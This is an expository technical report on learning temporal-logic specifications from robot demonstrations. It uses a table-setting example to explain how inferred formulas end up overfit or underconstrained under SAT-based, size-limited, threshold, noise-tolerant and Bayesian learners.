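# Overfit and underconstrained temporal-logic specifications inferred from demonstrations

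## What does it mean to infer a specification, and in what ways can the result be wrong?

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that divides sequences of events into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Engineers use such formulas to specify what a program or robot should do over time, such as return to its charger repeatedly or stay out of a room until someone has unlocked it. The best-known temporal logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977.

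*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two ways to obtain a formula. A person can supply it, either directly in logic or through an interface such as structured English or a graphical editor, which software translates into logic. Alternatively, a program can learn it from examples of good behaviour, sometimes with bad examples as well. Learning is attractive because writing formulas by hand is "notoriously challenging and error-prone" (Neider and Roy, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, 2025), while many people who can't write a formula can show a robot how to do a task such as setting a table. But many formulas fit any small set of correct demonstrations, so the one the program returns may permit unwanted behaviour or forbid acceptable behaviour.

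### Traces, propositions and operators

A robot's raw state is a list of numbers, such as coordinates, joint angles and sensor readings. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, like "the plate is on the table". A labelling function maps each raw state to the set of propositions true in it. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) tracked eight pieces of tableware in a table-setting task with a motion-capture system, and counted a piece as placed once its pose fell within fixed tolerances of the intended spot. No formula can distinguish two states with the same labels, even if they look different to a person.

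A trace records one execution by listing the propositions that are true at each step. Tumova and colleagues describe a mobile robot in a small building. It leaves its charger, crosses the lab and enters the kitchen, all within range of the wifi router, and the trace begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. In this example, a new step begins whenever the set of true propositions changes, but one can also record the propositions at fixed intervals.

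Four operators connect the steps:

- **G** p ("globally"): p holds at every step from now on.
- **F** p ("finally", or "eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- **X** p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- p **U** q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

The operator U is stricter than the English word "until". "NOT bowl U plate" requires that the bowl stay off the table until the plate arrives, and also that the plate eventually arrive. Operators can be nested. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a delivery robot whose rule is G(pickup → X(NOT pickup U deliver)), which means that every pickup is followed by a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. A formula with no temporal operator concerns only the first step.

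Pnueli's logic describes executions that never end, such as those of a server or a patrol robot. For tasks that end, such as setting a table, researchers use LTLf, the version for finite traces. Its standard reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax stays the same, but some meanings change. At the last step, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. GF p means that p holds infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only that p holds at the last step on a finite one.

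Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no propositions with thresholds on real-valued signals, such as "the distance to the router is at most 10 metres". It also adds time bounds to the operators, so a formula can require the robot to reach the kitchen within 60 seconds. The degree to which a trajectory satisfies a formula is called its robustness, a signed margin that is positive when the formula holds and negative when the trajectory violates it. For a single threshold, the margin is the distance to the threshold. NOT flips the sign, AND takes the smaller of two margins, G takes the worst moment in the interval, and F takes the best. If the rule is to stay always within 10 metres of the router, a robot that strays no further than 8 metres has a robustness of +2, and one that reaches 13 metres has −3. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020)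 describes robustness as approximately the distance by which one could perturb the signal before the verdict changes. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler's *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* presents an algorithm that computes it in time linear in the size of the signal.

### From examples to a formula

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) states the inference problem in a form that the survey by Neider and Roy also adopts. The input is a sample, which consists of a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative traces, either of which may be empty. The output is a formula consistent with the sample, meaning that every positive trace satisfies it and every negative trace violates it. Neider and Gavran ask for the smallest consistent formula and note that several formulas with different meanings can tie for smallest. Demonstrations are positive examples, so a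 program that learns only from them has an empty negative set.

Consistency concerns only the traces in the sample, but the person cares about how the formula classifies all the others. The language of a formula is the set of all traces that satisfy it, and the target formula is the one that accepts exactly what the person would accept. Roy and Huang measure the error of a learned formula as the probability that a trace drawn at random from some distribution satisfies either the learned formula or the target, but not both. A formula can be consistent with the whole sample and still have a large error.

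Shah, Kamath and colleagues say the inferred formula can be used as input to software that synthesises a controller, as a reward signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), or as a monitor that checks executions. Using it as a reward takes an extra step, because rewards normally depend on the current state and a formula depends on the whole history. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) compile the formula into a small machine whose state is whatever remains of the requirement. If the rule is "a bowl eventually, but not before the plate", the machine moves to the state "a bowl eventually" once the plate is down. An execution receives a reward of +1 if it ends up satisfying the formula and −1 if it violates it.

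### A plate, a bowl and a fork

Suppose a robot can place a plate, a bowl and a fork on a table, each at most once and one at a time, and can stop at any point. There are 16 executions: one with no objects, three with one object, six with two and six with all three. A person wants the bowl on the table and the plate placed before it, and does not care about the fork. The target is formula B in the table. The person gives one demonstration, "plate, bowl", and all four formulas fit it.

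| Formula | Executions it accepts | Accepted, though the target rejects them | Rejected, though the target accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = F bowl | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| B = F bowl AND (NOT bowl U plate) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C = B AND G NOT fork | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D = F bowl AND G NOT fork | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The four executions B accepts are "plate, bowl", "plate, bowl, fork", "plate, fork, bowl" and "fork, plate, bowl". Formula A omits the requirement to place the plate, so it accepts any execution that includes the bowl, even the bowl alone or the bowl followed by the plate. Because A fits the data but accepts traces the target rejects, it is underconstrained.

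C keeps the rule about the plate and adds a ban on forks, because the demonstrator happened not to place one. As a result, C accepts only one of the four acceptable executions, the demonstration itself. An overfit formula, such as C, fits the data but rejects traces the target accepts.

D is both overfit and underconstrained. It accepts the bowl alone, which the person would reject, and rejects "plate, fork, bowl", which the person would accept. Counting accepted executions would not reveal this, because D accepts three and the target accepts four, even though the demonstration is the only execution both accept.

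The three objects come from Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, where C and D are the two candidate rules between which a robot is uncertain. (Their text has the relation between the two backwards: every execution that satisfies C also satisfies D, and not the other way round.)

The same observation can lead to either error. In their paper on uncertain specifications, Shah, Li and Shah imagine a learner that only ever sees the teacher put the dishes down before the cutlery. This order could be a social convention or a coincidence, and the demonstrations would be identical either way. The formula is underconstrained if the order is a convention and the learner leaves it out, and overfit if the order is a coincidence and the learner includes it.

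Published examples include both overfit and underconstrained specifications. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an overfit one, for a robot that moves among two ordinary regions and a dangerous one. In the positive trace, the robot visits the first ordinary region and then stays in the second. In the negative trace, it enters the dangerous region and never leaves. One formula that separates the two traces requires the robot to start in the first region and remain in the second from the next step on. The developer only wanted to keep the robot from getting stuck in the dangerous region. Because the robot is in one region at a time, the formula accepts exactly one trace, the positive example. It is badly overfit even though the sample included a negative trace.

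The same paper gives an example of the opposite error. Two processes compete for a shared resource, and the learner receives one correct run. It could output only the proposition that the first process is at its first instruction. This is true at the start of every run, including runs in which the two processes later block each other forever, so the formula rules out none of the faults an analyst would look for.

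Shah, Kamath and colleagues also inferred an overfit rule, from 71 demonstrations of table setting by six people. The true rule on order covered only the large plate, the small plate and the bowl. Under one of the two priors (initial weightings of formulas) they tried, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon. Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke that order. The formula therefore doesn't fit all the data, which is possible because their learner tolerates a few exceptions. But it arose in the same way as C, because the learner turned a habit of the demonstrators into a requirement.

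### Two meanings of "overfit"

Some papers in this literature use "overfitting" more loosely. Neider and Gavran point out that a consistent formula is easy to construct if its size doesn't matter. One can describe the first place where each pair of a positive and a negative trace differs, then join the descriptions together. They call the result "overfitting the sample". Neider and Roy describe this kind of formula in the same way, as do Zhang and colleagues. They object that it lists differences between examples without capturing a pattern, not that it is too strict.

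The formula may well be too loose. For example, the positive trace could be "plate, bowl" and the negative trace the bowl alone. They first differ at the step after the start, where one has a plate and the other a bowl, so the construction yields "X plate". This formula accepts all five executions that begin with the plate, including two that have no bowl, which the target rejects. It also rejects "fork, plate, bowl", which the target accepts. In the terms used for A to D, the formula is both overfit and underconstrained.

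*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) uses "overfitting" in a way that is closer to the narrow sense. There, a learner overfits when it minimises the language of its answer with no limit on the answer's size, and ends up accepting only the examples it saw. C overfits in exactly this way. From here on, this report uses "overfit" only in the narrow sense, for a formula that rejects something the target accepts. Some robotics papers call such formulas over-constrained.

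### Why the two errors cost different things

Common measures of quality give a single number that does not show whether the robot will be too fussy or will do something the person objects to. If all 16 executions are equally likely, the error as Roy and Huang define it is 3/16 for C, 5/16 for D and 7/16 for A. Shah, Kamath and colleagues instead divide the number of clauses the two formulas share by the number that appear in either. This gives 2/3 for C, 1/2 for A and 1/3 for D, so A and D swap places in the ranking.

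A robot that plans with C puts down the plate, then the bowl, and stops. A guest who wanted a fork would not get one, but the plan is still acceptable because the target accepts every execution that C accepts. This is why Shah, Kamath and colleagues say that superfluous ordering constraints "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". This holds only if the formula includes all of the target's other constraints. D bans forks as C does, but it still allows a bowl with no plate.

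Lost flexibility can also leave the robot with no valid plan. If someone has already laid a fork, for example, no plan satisfies C, although the robot could continue under B. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports the general version of this problem. A cautious robot could obey every constraint that the data have not ruled out, but in most realistic settings there are so many that no plan satisfies them all.

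With A, the robot always has a plan, but the plan may be wrong. Setting down only the bowl satisfies A in one move, so a planner that prefers short executions will choose it. If A also defines the reward, the robot receives +1 for doing this, and if A is also used as the monitor, the monitor reports success.

When the formulas are used only as monitors, C's errors are easier to notice than A's. C raises an alarm on three of the four acceptable executions, so whoever receives the alarms will learn that something is wrong the first time a fork is put down. A raises no alarm on seven of the twelve unacceptable executions, and someone has to look at the table to discover those errors.

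## Why do correct demonstrations fit so many formulas, and how do learners pick one?

A correct demonstration eliminates only the formulas that reject it. The table-setting example has 16 executions, so there are 65,536 ways to divide them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and LTLf has a formula for each. The demonstration "plate, bowl" eliminates half of these, leaving 32,768. If the person demonstrates all four executions that the target accepts, 4,096 remain. These differ only in which of the other twelve executions they accept, and no further demonstration can separate them because the person has no acceptable execution left to show.

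The formulas that fit a set of correct demonstrations range from "true", which accepts every trace, to a formula that lists the demonstrations and accepts nothing else. Ehlers, Gavran and Neider (2020) describe this range in *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* and remark that both extremes "make little sense". They conclude that a learner needs a parameter for how tight its answer should be. The demonstrations don't supply a value for that parameter.

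### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked whether unlimited data would solve the problem. His learner receives an endless sequence of positive examples that includes everything the target accepts, and it makes a guess after each example. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on one correct answer. Gold proved that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed on every target in the class and every order of presentation. Roy and colleagues note that the result applies to LTLf formulas.

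The proof constructs a sequence of demonstrations on which the learner never settles. Suppose a robot has a warning lamp. One possible rule, G lamp, requires the lamp to be always on and allows runs of any length. Other possible rules add a limit, such as "at most one step" or "at most two steps". If a learner that can identify every rule with a limit sees only one-step runs, it must eventually guess "at most one step". The teacher then adds two-step runs until the learner guesses "at most two steps", then adds three-step runs, and so on. The full sequence contains runs of every length, so it is a legitimate presentation of G lamp, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never identifies G lamp.

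The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers a very large class and the worst possible order of examples. It leaves several things open:

- **Finite classes.** Only finitely many formulas exist up to a given size, if the set of propositions is fixed. A learner can always guess one whose language is as small as the examples permit. Eventually the examples eliminate every formula that rejects something the target accepts, and the target's language is then the smallest one left. This works only if the target is within the size limit.
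- **Negative examples.** A learner that receives both kinds of example can go through all formulas from shortest to longest and keep the first one that fits. Every wrong formula eventually meets an example that refutes it.
- **Random examples.** The teacher in the proof chooses examples to mislead the learner. A learner might still succeed with high probability if the examples arrive at random.

### Can a preference for short descriptions solve the problem?

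Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi developed the statistical reply to Gold in *"Ideal Learning" of Natural Language* (2007), which concerns how children learn grammar from the sentences they hear. Their ideal learner picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description, counting both the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. The learner is "ideal" because no program can find the shortest description in general. An over-general hypothesis may be short, but every example takes more bits to encode because the hypothesis leaves more possibilities to choose among.

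The four formulas from the table-setting example show the trade-off. Suppose we arbitrarily assign five bits to each distinct subformula. If a formula accepts N executions, it takes another log₂ N bits to specify which one the person demonstrated.

| Formula | Executions it accepts | Bits for the formula | Bits per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = F bowl | 11 | 10 | 3.46 |
| B = F bowl AND (NOT bowl U plate), the target | 4 | 30 | 2 |
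| C = B AND G NOT fork | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| D = F bowl AND G NOT fork | 3 | 30 | 1.58 |

If the person picks at random among the four acceptable executions, C and D soon drop out, because three of the four include a fork. A is cheaper than B at first, but it costs 1.46 bits more per demonstration, and from the 14th demonstration on B has the shorter total. The over-general formula loses without any negative example. (Bayesian learners get a similar effect from the size principle, which gives the more restrictive of two fitting hypotheses the higher likelihood.)

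This argument depends on how the person chooses demonstrations. If they always do "plate, bowl" out of habit, every demonstration satisfies C, and from the 13th demonstration on it has the shortest total of the four. More data then makes the learner more confident in an overfit formula. The ideal learner is good at predicting the next demonstration, but its predictions match what the person would accept only if every acceptable execution has a reasonable chance of being demonstrated. People usually demonstrate a task the way they like to do it, rather than choosing at random among all the ways they would tolerate.

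### The smallest formula that fits

Practical learners use simpler rules. Neider and Gavran look for the smallest consistent formula, measuring size by the number of distinct subformulas. By this measure, A has size 2 and B has size 6.

Their program uses a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. For a given size n, some variables encode which proposition or operator is at each of the formula's n nodes, and which nodes each operator applies to. Other variables record whether each subformula holds at each step of each trace. The constraints enforce the meaning of the operators and require the whole formula to be true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. The program starts at n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a solution, so no smaller formula fits the traces.

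Without negative examples the search is pointless, because "true" always fits. With a few, the search tends to stop too early. In the earlier sample, where "plate, bowl" is the positive trace and the bowl alone is the negative one, two formulas of size 2 fit. X plate requires the plate to be the first object down and, as before, is both overfit and underconstrained. F plate requires a plate at some point. It is underconstrained because it accepts 11 executions, seven of which the target rejects. When formulas tie like this, the user gets whichever one the solver happens to find. The program can also list other formulas that fit, which at least lets the user see that the examples don't determine a single formula.

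Adding the plate alone as a second negative trace rules out both formulas but still doesn't yield the target. The formula XX bowl, which requires the bowl to be on the table after the second placement, has size 3 and fits all three traces. But it accepts "bowl, plate", which has the order wrong, and rejects "plate, fork, bowl", which is correct.

The method does much better when negative examples are plentiful and varied. Neider and Gavran generated 192 samples, each containing 50 to 5,000 random traces labelled with a known formula. The SAT method often ran out of time on samples of more than 2,000 traces, so they also tried a faster variant, which learns small formulas from subsets of the sample and combines them in a decision tree. One of these small formulas was often the one used to label the traces. But random traces violate a rule in many different ways, while people demonstrating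 a task normally don't violate it at all, so someone has to produce negative examples on purpose or label them in response to the learner's queries.

### The tightest formula of limited size

If there are only positive examples, a learner can prefer a small language to a small formula. Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko proposed this in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2018) for deterministic finite automata, simple machines that read a trace step by step and end in an accepting or rejecting state. Roy and colleagues extended the idea to LTLf. The user chooses a size limit n, and the learner looks for a formula that meets three conditions:

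1. Every demonstration satisfies it.
2. Its size is at most n.
3. No other formula that meets the first two conditions accepts a strictly smaller set of traces.

The size limit is there to stop the learner from simply listing the demonstrations.

One of Roy and colleagues' algorithms is a counterexample-guided search. It begins with "true" as its current answer and an empty list of negative traces. At each round a solver proposes a formula of size at most n that accepts every demonstration and rejects every trace on the list. What happens next depends on how the proposal compares with the current answer:

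- If the two accept exactly the same traces, the algorithm discards the proposal.
- If the proposal is strictly tighter, it becomes the current answer. The algorithm finds a trace that only the old answer accepts, and adds it to the list.
- Otherwise, the proposal accepts some trace that the current answer rejects. The algorithm adds that trace to the list, which eliminates the proposal.

The search ends when the solver has nothing left to propose.

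Nobody has judged the traces on this list unacceptable, so they are not negative examples in the usual sense. If the current answer is B and the solver proposes C, the algorithm may put "plate, bowl, fork" on the list, even though the person would be happy with it. From then on, the search treats this trace as forbidden.

Several formulas can meet all three conditions, because two languages can overlap without either containing the other. With "plate, bowl" as the only demonstration and a limit of n = 2, both F bowl and X plate qualify. Of the two, only F bowl accepts the bowl alone, and only X plate accepts the plate alone. Roy and colleagues present algorithms that return one such formula, and they leave finding all of them to future work.

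The size limit n also determines which error is likely. If n is too small to express the target, any formula that fits a full set of demonstrations must be underconstrained. If n is large, the answer may be overfit. B has size 6, but at n = 6 the learner can't return it from the single demonstration "plate, bowl", because X(plate AND X bowl), of size 5, also fits and accepts only two of the four executions that B accepts. B becomes the only possible answer once the person has demonstrated all four.

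Roy and colleagues tested two algorithms on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 positive traces for each pattern and a limit of n = 10. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as specific as the true one for five patterns, and the counterexample-guided algorithm did so for three. In the other cases, the learned formula accepted some trace that the true formula rejects, so it was underconstrained despite the 10,000 examples. The successes may include overfit formulas, since a formula stricter than the true one also counts as "at least as specific".

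The experiment only approximated the rule, so these results don't measure how well the rule itself works. Each run had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. To guarantee a minimal answer, the faster algorithm would have to compare formulas on traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, but the experiment capped trace length at eight steps. Two of the 12 patterns, as written, also exceed the size limit of ten subformulas.

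The same paper applies the algorithms to simulated flights of an unmanned aircraft, sorted into three clusters. One of the learned formulas means that the aircraft either glides all the time or never glides. This could be a constraint on how it flies or just a feature of the flights in that cluster, and positive examples aren't enough to determine which. Roy and colleagues want to explain a system's behaviour, and a concise description of what it did may be enough for that, but it is a weaker basis for specifying what a robot must do.

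### Tight thresholds

In STL, the learner also has to choose numbers. If a robot never strayed more than 8 metres from its router, then "always within 8 metres", "always within 10 metres" and "always within 1,000 metres" all fit. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues present a tool that takes a set of traces and a template, such as "x always stays below a", and fills in the unknown thresholds and time bounds. It searches for values that make the formula true of every trace but tight, meaning that the traces satisfy it with little room to spare.

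Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026), in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, tried TeLEx on 20 trajectories of a robot avoiding an obstacle in a corridor. Ten trajectories passed on each side, and each lasted 24 time steps. They used three templates:

| Template | Formula that TeLEx returned | Trajectories that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| One range for x throughout | x between −0.35 and 3.16 | All 20 |
| One box for x and y throughout | The same range for x, and y between −1.35 and 1.27 | All 20 |
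| Two boxes, one after the other | x between −0.35 and 1.69 during steps 0–18, and between 2.16 and 3.16 during steps 15–25, with a range for y in each box | None |

No trajectory can satisfy the third formula, because it requires x to be both below 1.69 and above 2.16 during steps 15 to 18. With the same template and boxes, the first period could have ended at step 12 and the second could have begun at step 20, and Grover and colleagues note that the 20 sample trajectories would easily have satisfied that formula. They don't identify the cause of the failure. This is a single example from a paper that proposes a rival logic, so it doesn't show how often TeLEx fails in this way. Even so, it shows that users should check the output against the traces, which takes very little work.

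The second formula is a more typical failure, even though it fits all the data. The trajectories pass the obstacle on both sides, so a box that contains them all also contains the space between them, where the obstacle is. A robot could satisfy the formula while driving into the obstacle. The box is as tight as a single box can be, but the template cannot express "left or right, but not through the middle".

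Tight thresholds also tend to overfit. Suppose the learner sets an upper bound at the highest value in 20 trajectories, and the robot then makes another acceptable run. If all 21 runs vary independently and in the same way, the new one has a 1 in 21 chance of going higher than the others and violating the formula. With four such bounds, as in the second template, the chance of violating at least one could be as high as 4 in 21, or 19%. More demonstrations reduce this risk, but they don't solve the problem of the obstacle in the middle of the box.

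### Tolerance for errors in the data

The methods so far assume that every example is labelled correctly. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) allows for wrong labels. The user sets a threshold κ, and the learner returns the smallest formula that misclassifies at most that fraction of the sample. It uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some constraints and satisfies as many of the others as it can. The rules of LTLf are compulsory constraints, while classifying each trace correctly is optional.

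Gaglione and colleagues tested the tolerant method on 148 samples, first with correct labels and then with up to 5% of the labels flipped. Neider and Gavran's exact method timed out on 36 of the clean samples and 124 of the noisy ones, because a formula that must account for every wrong label tends to be long. With κ = 0.1, the tolerant method timed out on 26 clean samples and 40 noisy ones.

But when the labels are right, tolerating errors can produce a formula that misclassifies correctly labelled traces. On the clean samples, the average formula had size 3.76 with the exact method and 2.59 with κ = 0.1. The exact method finds the smallest formula that fits every trace, so any smaller formula must get at least one wrong. The experiment measured time and formula size, but not whether the formulas matched the patterns behind the data.

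Gaglione and colleagues give an extreme example of how tolerating errors can lead to a trivial formula. With one positive trace, 99 negative ones and a required accuracy of 90%, the formula "false" is a minimal answer. It rejects every trace, which is correct for 99% of them. In the decision-tree version of their method, they fix this by giving each class half of the total weight, which reduces the accuracy of "false" to 50%.

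Equal weights don't protect a rule that matters in only a few traces of one kind. Suppose a sample of table settings has 50 positive traces and 50 negative ones. In 47 of the negative traces the bowl never arrives, and in the other three it arrives before the plate. B classifies all 100 correctly. A, which has no rule about order, gets only the last three wrong, for a loss of 3%. With κ = 0.05, the search stops at size 2, before reaching B. Equal weights don't change this because the two groups are already the same size. A learner with this threshold can miss any rule that affects no more than 5% of the sample. This is a serious problem for safety rules, since violations that people work hard to avoid will be rare in the records.

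Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, deal with errors in the traces, such as those from a faulty sensor. Each recorded trace stands for a group of all traces within Hamming distance k of it, meaning those that differ from it in at most k true-or-false entries. A trace with ten steps and eight propositions has 80 entries, so its group contains 81 traces for k = 1 and 3,241 for k = 2. The formula has to accept at least one member of each positive trace's group and reject at least one member of each negative trace's group. A threshold κ allows the formula to fail on some groups.

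This can also weaken a rule. Suppose the target is G NOT danger, and a negative trace enters the danger zone once, halfway through. The shorter formula NOT danger concerns only the first step, so it accepts the recorded trace. But it rejects a trace at distance 1 in which the robot is also in danger at the first step, and that is enough for the learner to return the formula. A robot that follows it may enter the danger zone at any time after the start.

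Fahim and colleagues compared their method with Gaglione and colleagues' MaxSAT learner and with a modified version of it that lets the user require certain propositions in the formula. In one set of tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. The original learner returned formulas with little connection to this rule, such as "the room is hot at the second step". Fahim and colleagues' method returned G(AC → occupied) in three of four tests, and the modified learner returned it in one.

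That formula lets the air conditioning run only while the room is occupied, which Fahim and colleagues acknowledge reverses the true rule. It is underconstrained because it accepts a run in which people sit in a hot room and the air conditioning never comes on. It is also overfit because it rejects a run in which the air conditioning comes on, as required, just after everyone has left. In these tests, the user required formulas to include the air conditioning and occupancy but did not require temperature, and no formula from the new method or the modified learner includes it.

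A second set of tests used six common patterns. Fahim and colleagues say that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five of them. None of the six formulas is equivalent to the true one:

| True formula | Formula from the new method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | G(x₁ → x₀) | Underconstrained |
| F x₁ → (NOT x₀ U x₁) | NOT x₀ U x₁ | Overfit |
| G NOT x₀ | NOT x₀ | Underconstrained |
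| (G NOT x₀) OR F(x₀ AND F x₁) | (x₁ → x₀) U x₀ | Both |
| F x₀ | x₀ | Overfit |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₀ U x₁ | Overfit |

The third row shows the same mistake as the danger-zone example. The modified learner also made this mistake, so the Hamming distance may not be the cause. The threshold κ ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 in these tests, which allows a lot of misclassification. The new method still did better than the original learner, which returned G x₀ in the third test, the opposite of the correct formula. The new method was usually slower, taking 73 seconds in the longest run. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

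### Where the choice comes from

The demonstration "plate, bowl" leads to a different formula under each of these rules. The smallest formula that fits is "true". The tightest formula of size 2 is either F bowl or X plate, depending on the solver. With a limit of 6, the formula is tighter still and can't be the target. The demonstration is the same in every case, so the differences between these formulas can't be evidence about what the person wanted. They come from preferences that the learner's designer, or the user who set n or κ, added to the data.

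If the rules people have in mind are short, a learner that favours short formulas will still be right more often than one that doesn't. Researchers would have to test that assumption on rules that people actually hold, because showing the learner another correctly set table does not test it.

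## What does Bayesian inference add?

Unlike the learners in the previous section, which return a single formula, a Bayesian learner returns a probability for each candidate formula, so a robot can account for its uncertainty about the formula when it acts. Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced this approach, called Bayesian specification inference, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). Their later supervised version also learns from examples labelled unacceptable.

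By Bayes' theorem, a formula's posterior (its probability after the demonstrations) is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The prior is the formula's probability before any demonstrations, and the likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations if that formula were the right one. The designer has to supply both, along with a list of candidate formulas.

### The candidates and their priors

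Every candidate is a set of clauses joined by AND. The template of Shah and colleagues allows three kinds:

- **Global clauses**, G p, require something to hold at every step. In table setting, the demonstrator's wrists must stay clear of a centrepiece.
- **Eventual clauses**, condition → F p, require a subtask to be completed if some condition holds at the start. A dessert spoon has to reach the table if the menu includes dessert.
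- **Ordering clauses**, condition → (NOT second U first), require one subtask to come before another.

The designer also supplies the propositions and the labelling function, and decides which propositions each kind of clause may contain. The learner only chooses which clauses to include. If all the conditions hold, the four formulas from the earlier example fit the template, with one clause in A, two each in B and D, and three in C. The delivery robot's rule that every pickup must lead to a delivery before the next pickup doesn't fit, because a global clause contains a single proposition and no nested operators.

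Each possible global or eventual clause has an 80% prior chance of being in the formula. In the example, B and C differ only in the ban on forks, so if that ban is on the designer's list, C starts out four times as probable as B.

For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues offer three priors:

- **Prior 1** puts all the subtasks in one fixed sequence, with every sequence equally probable.
- **Prior 2** shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 30% chance of a cut after each subtask. Each chain has a fixed order, but the chains don't constrain each other.
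- **Prior 3** arranges the subtasks in trees. A subtask must come before everything below it in its tree, and separate branches are free.

These priors rule out some ordinary tasks. Prior 1 gives zero probability to any task that leaves some of the order free, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. Prior 2 can't represent a task in which the plate must come before both the bowl and the fork, but those two can go in either order. Prior 3 can represent that task, but not one in which the bowl must come after both the plate and the fork, with those two in either order, because each item in a tree has only one parent. In that case, a learner using prior 3 would have to impose an order between the plate and the fork, which is overfit, or drop one of the two requirements, which leaves the formula underconstrained.

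### A likelihood that doubles with every clause

The likelihood follows the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts. If a demonstrator picks at random among the executions a formula accepts, a formula that accepts four executions gives each a probability of 1/4, and one that accepts a single execution gives it a probability of 1. The more restrictive formula therefore has a higher likelihood when both accept the demonstration.

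To apply this exactly, the learner would need to know how many executions satisfy each formula and how easy they are to produce in the environment (the methods in the next section model this). Shah and colleagues instead count clauses and treat every combination of true and false clauses as equally probable. A formula with N clauses has 2^N such combinations and accepts only the one in which every clause is true, a share of 1/2^N. The likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula is therefore proportional to 2^N.

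For the four formulas, the approximation is reasonable:

| Formula | Clauses | Share accepted, by clause count | Actual share of the 16 executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = F bowl | 1 | 1/2 | 11/16 |
| B = F bowl AND (NOT bowl U plate) | 2 | 1/4 | 4/16 |
| C = B AND G NOT fork | 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| D = F bowl AND G NOT fork | 2 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

The clause count works badly for long sequences. It rewards them much more than the size principle would, because the template includes an ordering clause for every pair in a chain, even when other clauses already imply it. A fixed order of four objects has six such clauses, which multiply the likelihood by 64, although four objects have only 24 possible orders. With eight objects, 28 clauses multiply the likelihood by about 268 million, although there are only 40,320 possible orders.

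The likelihood also depends on how the formula is written. B already requires a plate, so adding the clause "F plate" does not change which executions B accepts, but it doubles the likelihood of every demonstration.

As an alternative, Shah and colleagues define a likelihood that doesn't depend on a formula's complexity. It gives a demonstration probability 1 − ε under any formula that accepts it and ε under any formula that doesn't. All four formulas accept "plate, bowl", so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, however often the learner sees that demonstration.

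The supervised version extends the clause count to traces labelled unacceptable. Of the 2^N combinations, 2^N − 1 contain at least one false clause, so the likelihood of a correctly rejected trace is proportional to 2^N/(2^N − 1). This is 4/3 for B and 8/7 for C, which slightly favours the simpler formula. But an unacceptable trace cannot refute C without also refuting B, because C rejects everything that B rejects. To refute C but not B, the learner has to see an acceptable execution with a fork in it.

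### What repetition does to the posterior

Suppose the four formulas start with equal priors, and the person repeatedly demonstrates "plate, bowl". Each demonstration multiplies the weight of A by 2, of B and D by 4, and of C by 8. After two demonstrations, the posterior probabilities of A, B, C and D are 4%, 16%, 64% and 16%.

| Demonstrations of "plate, bowl" | A | B (the target) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
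| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 94% | 3% |

The learner becomes almost certain of an overfit formula after five correct demonstrations. Replacing the crude clause count with the actual number of accepted executions would not prevent this, since C would have a posterior probability of 85% after two demonstrations and above 99% after five.

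The problem arises because multiplying the likelihoods treats each demonstration as independent evidence. If B were the rule and the person chose at random among its four acceptable executions, the probability of seeing "plate, bowl" five times in a row would be 1 in 1,024, whereas under C it is certain. The inference is sound if the demonstrator really chooses at random. But a person who sets the table the same way every time, or who has no fork within reach, has provided roughly the same evidence five times.

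In Shah and colleagues' work on interactive robot training, a robot that learned from demonstrations alone could become confident in a belief that matched the target poorly. They suggest this may be due to "confirmation bias", where identical demonstrations raise the probability of an over-constrained formula.

A learner could count identical demonstrations only once. C would then stay at 44% and B at 22% no matter how often the person repeated "plate, bowl". C would still lead, but the learner would remain unsure. But this approach would also discard real evidence when a demonstrator does choose independently each time.

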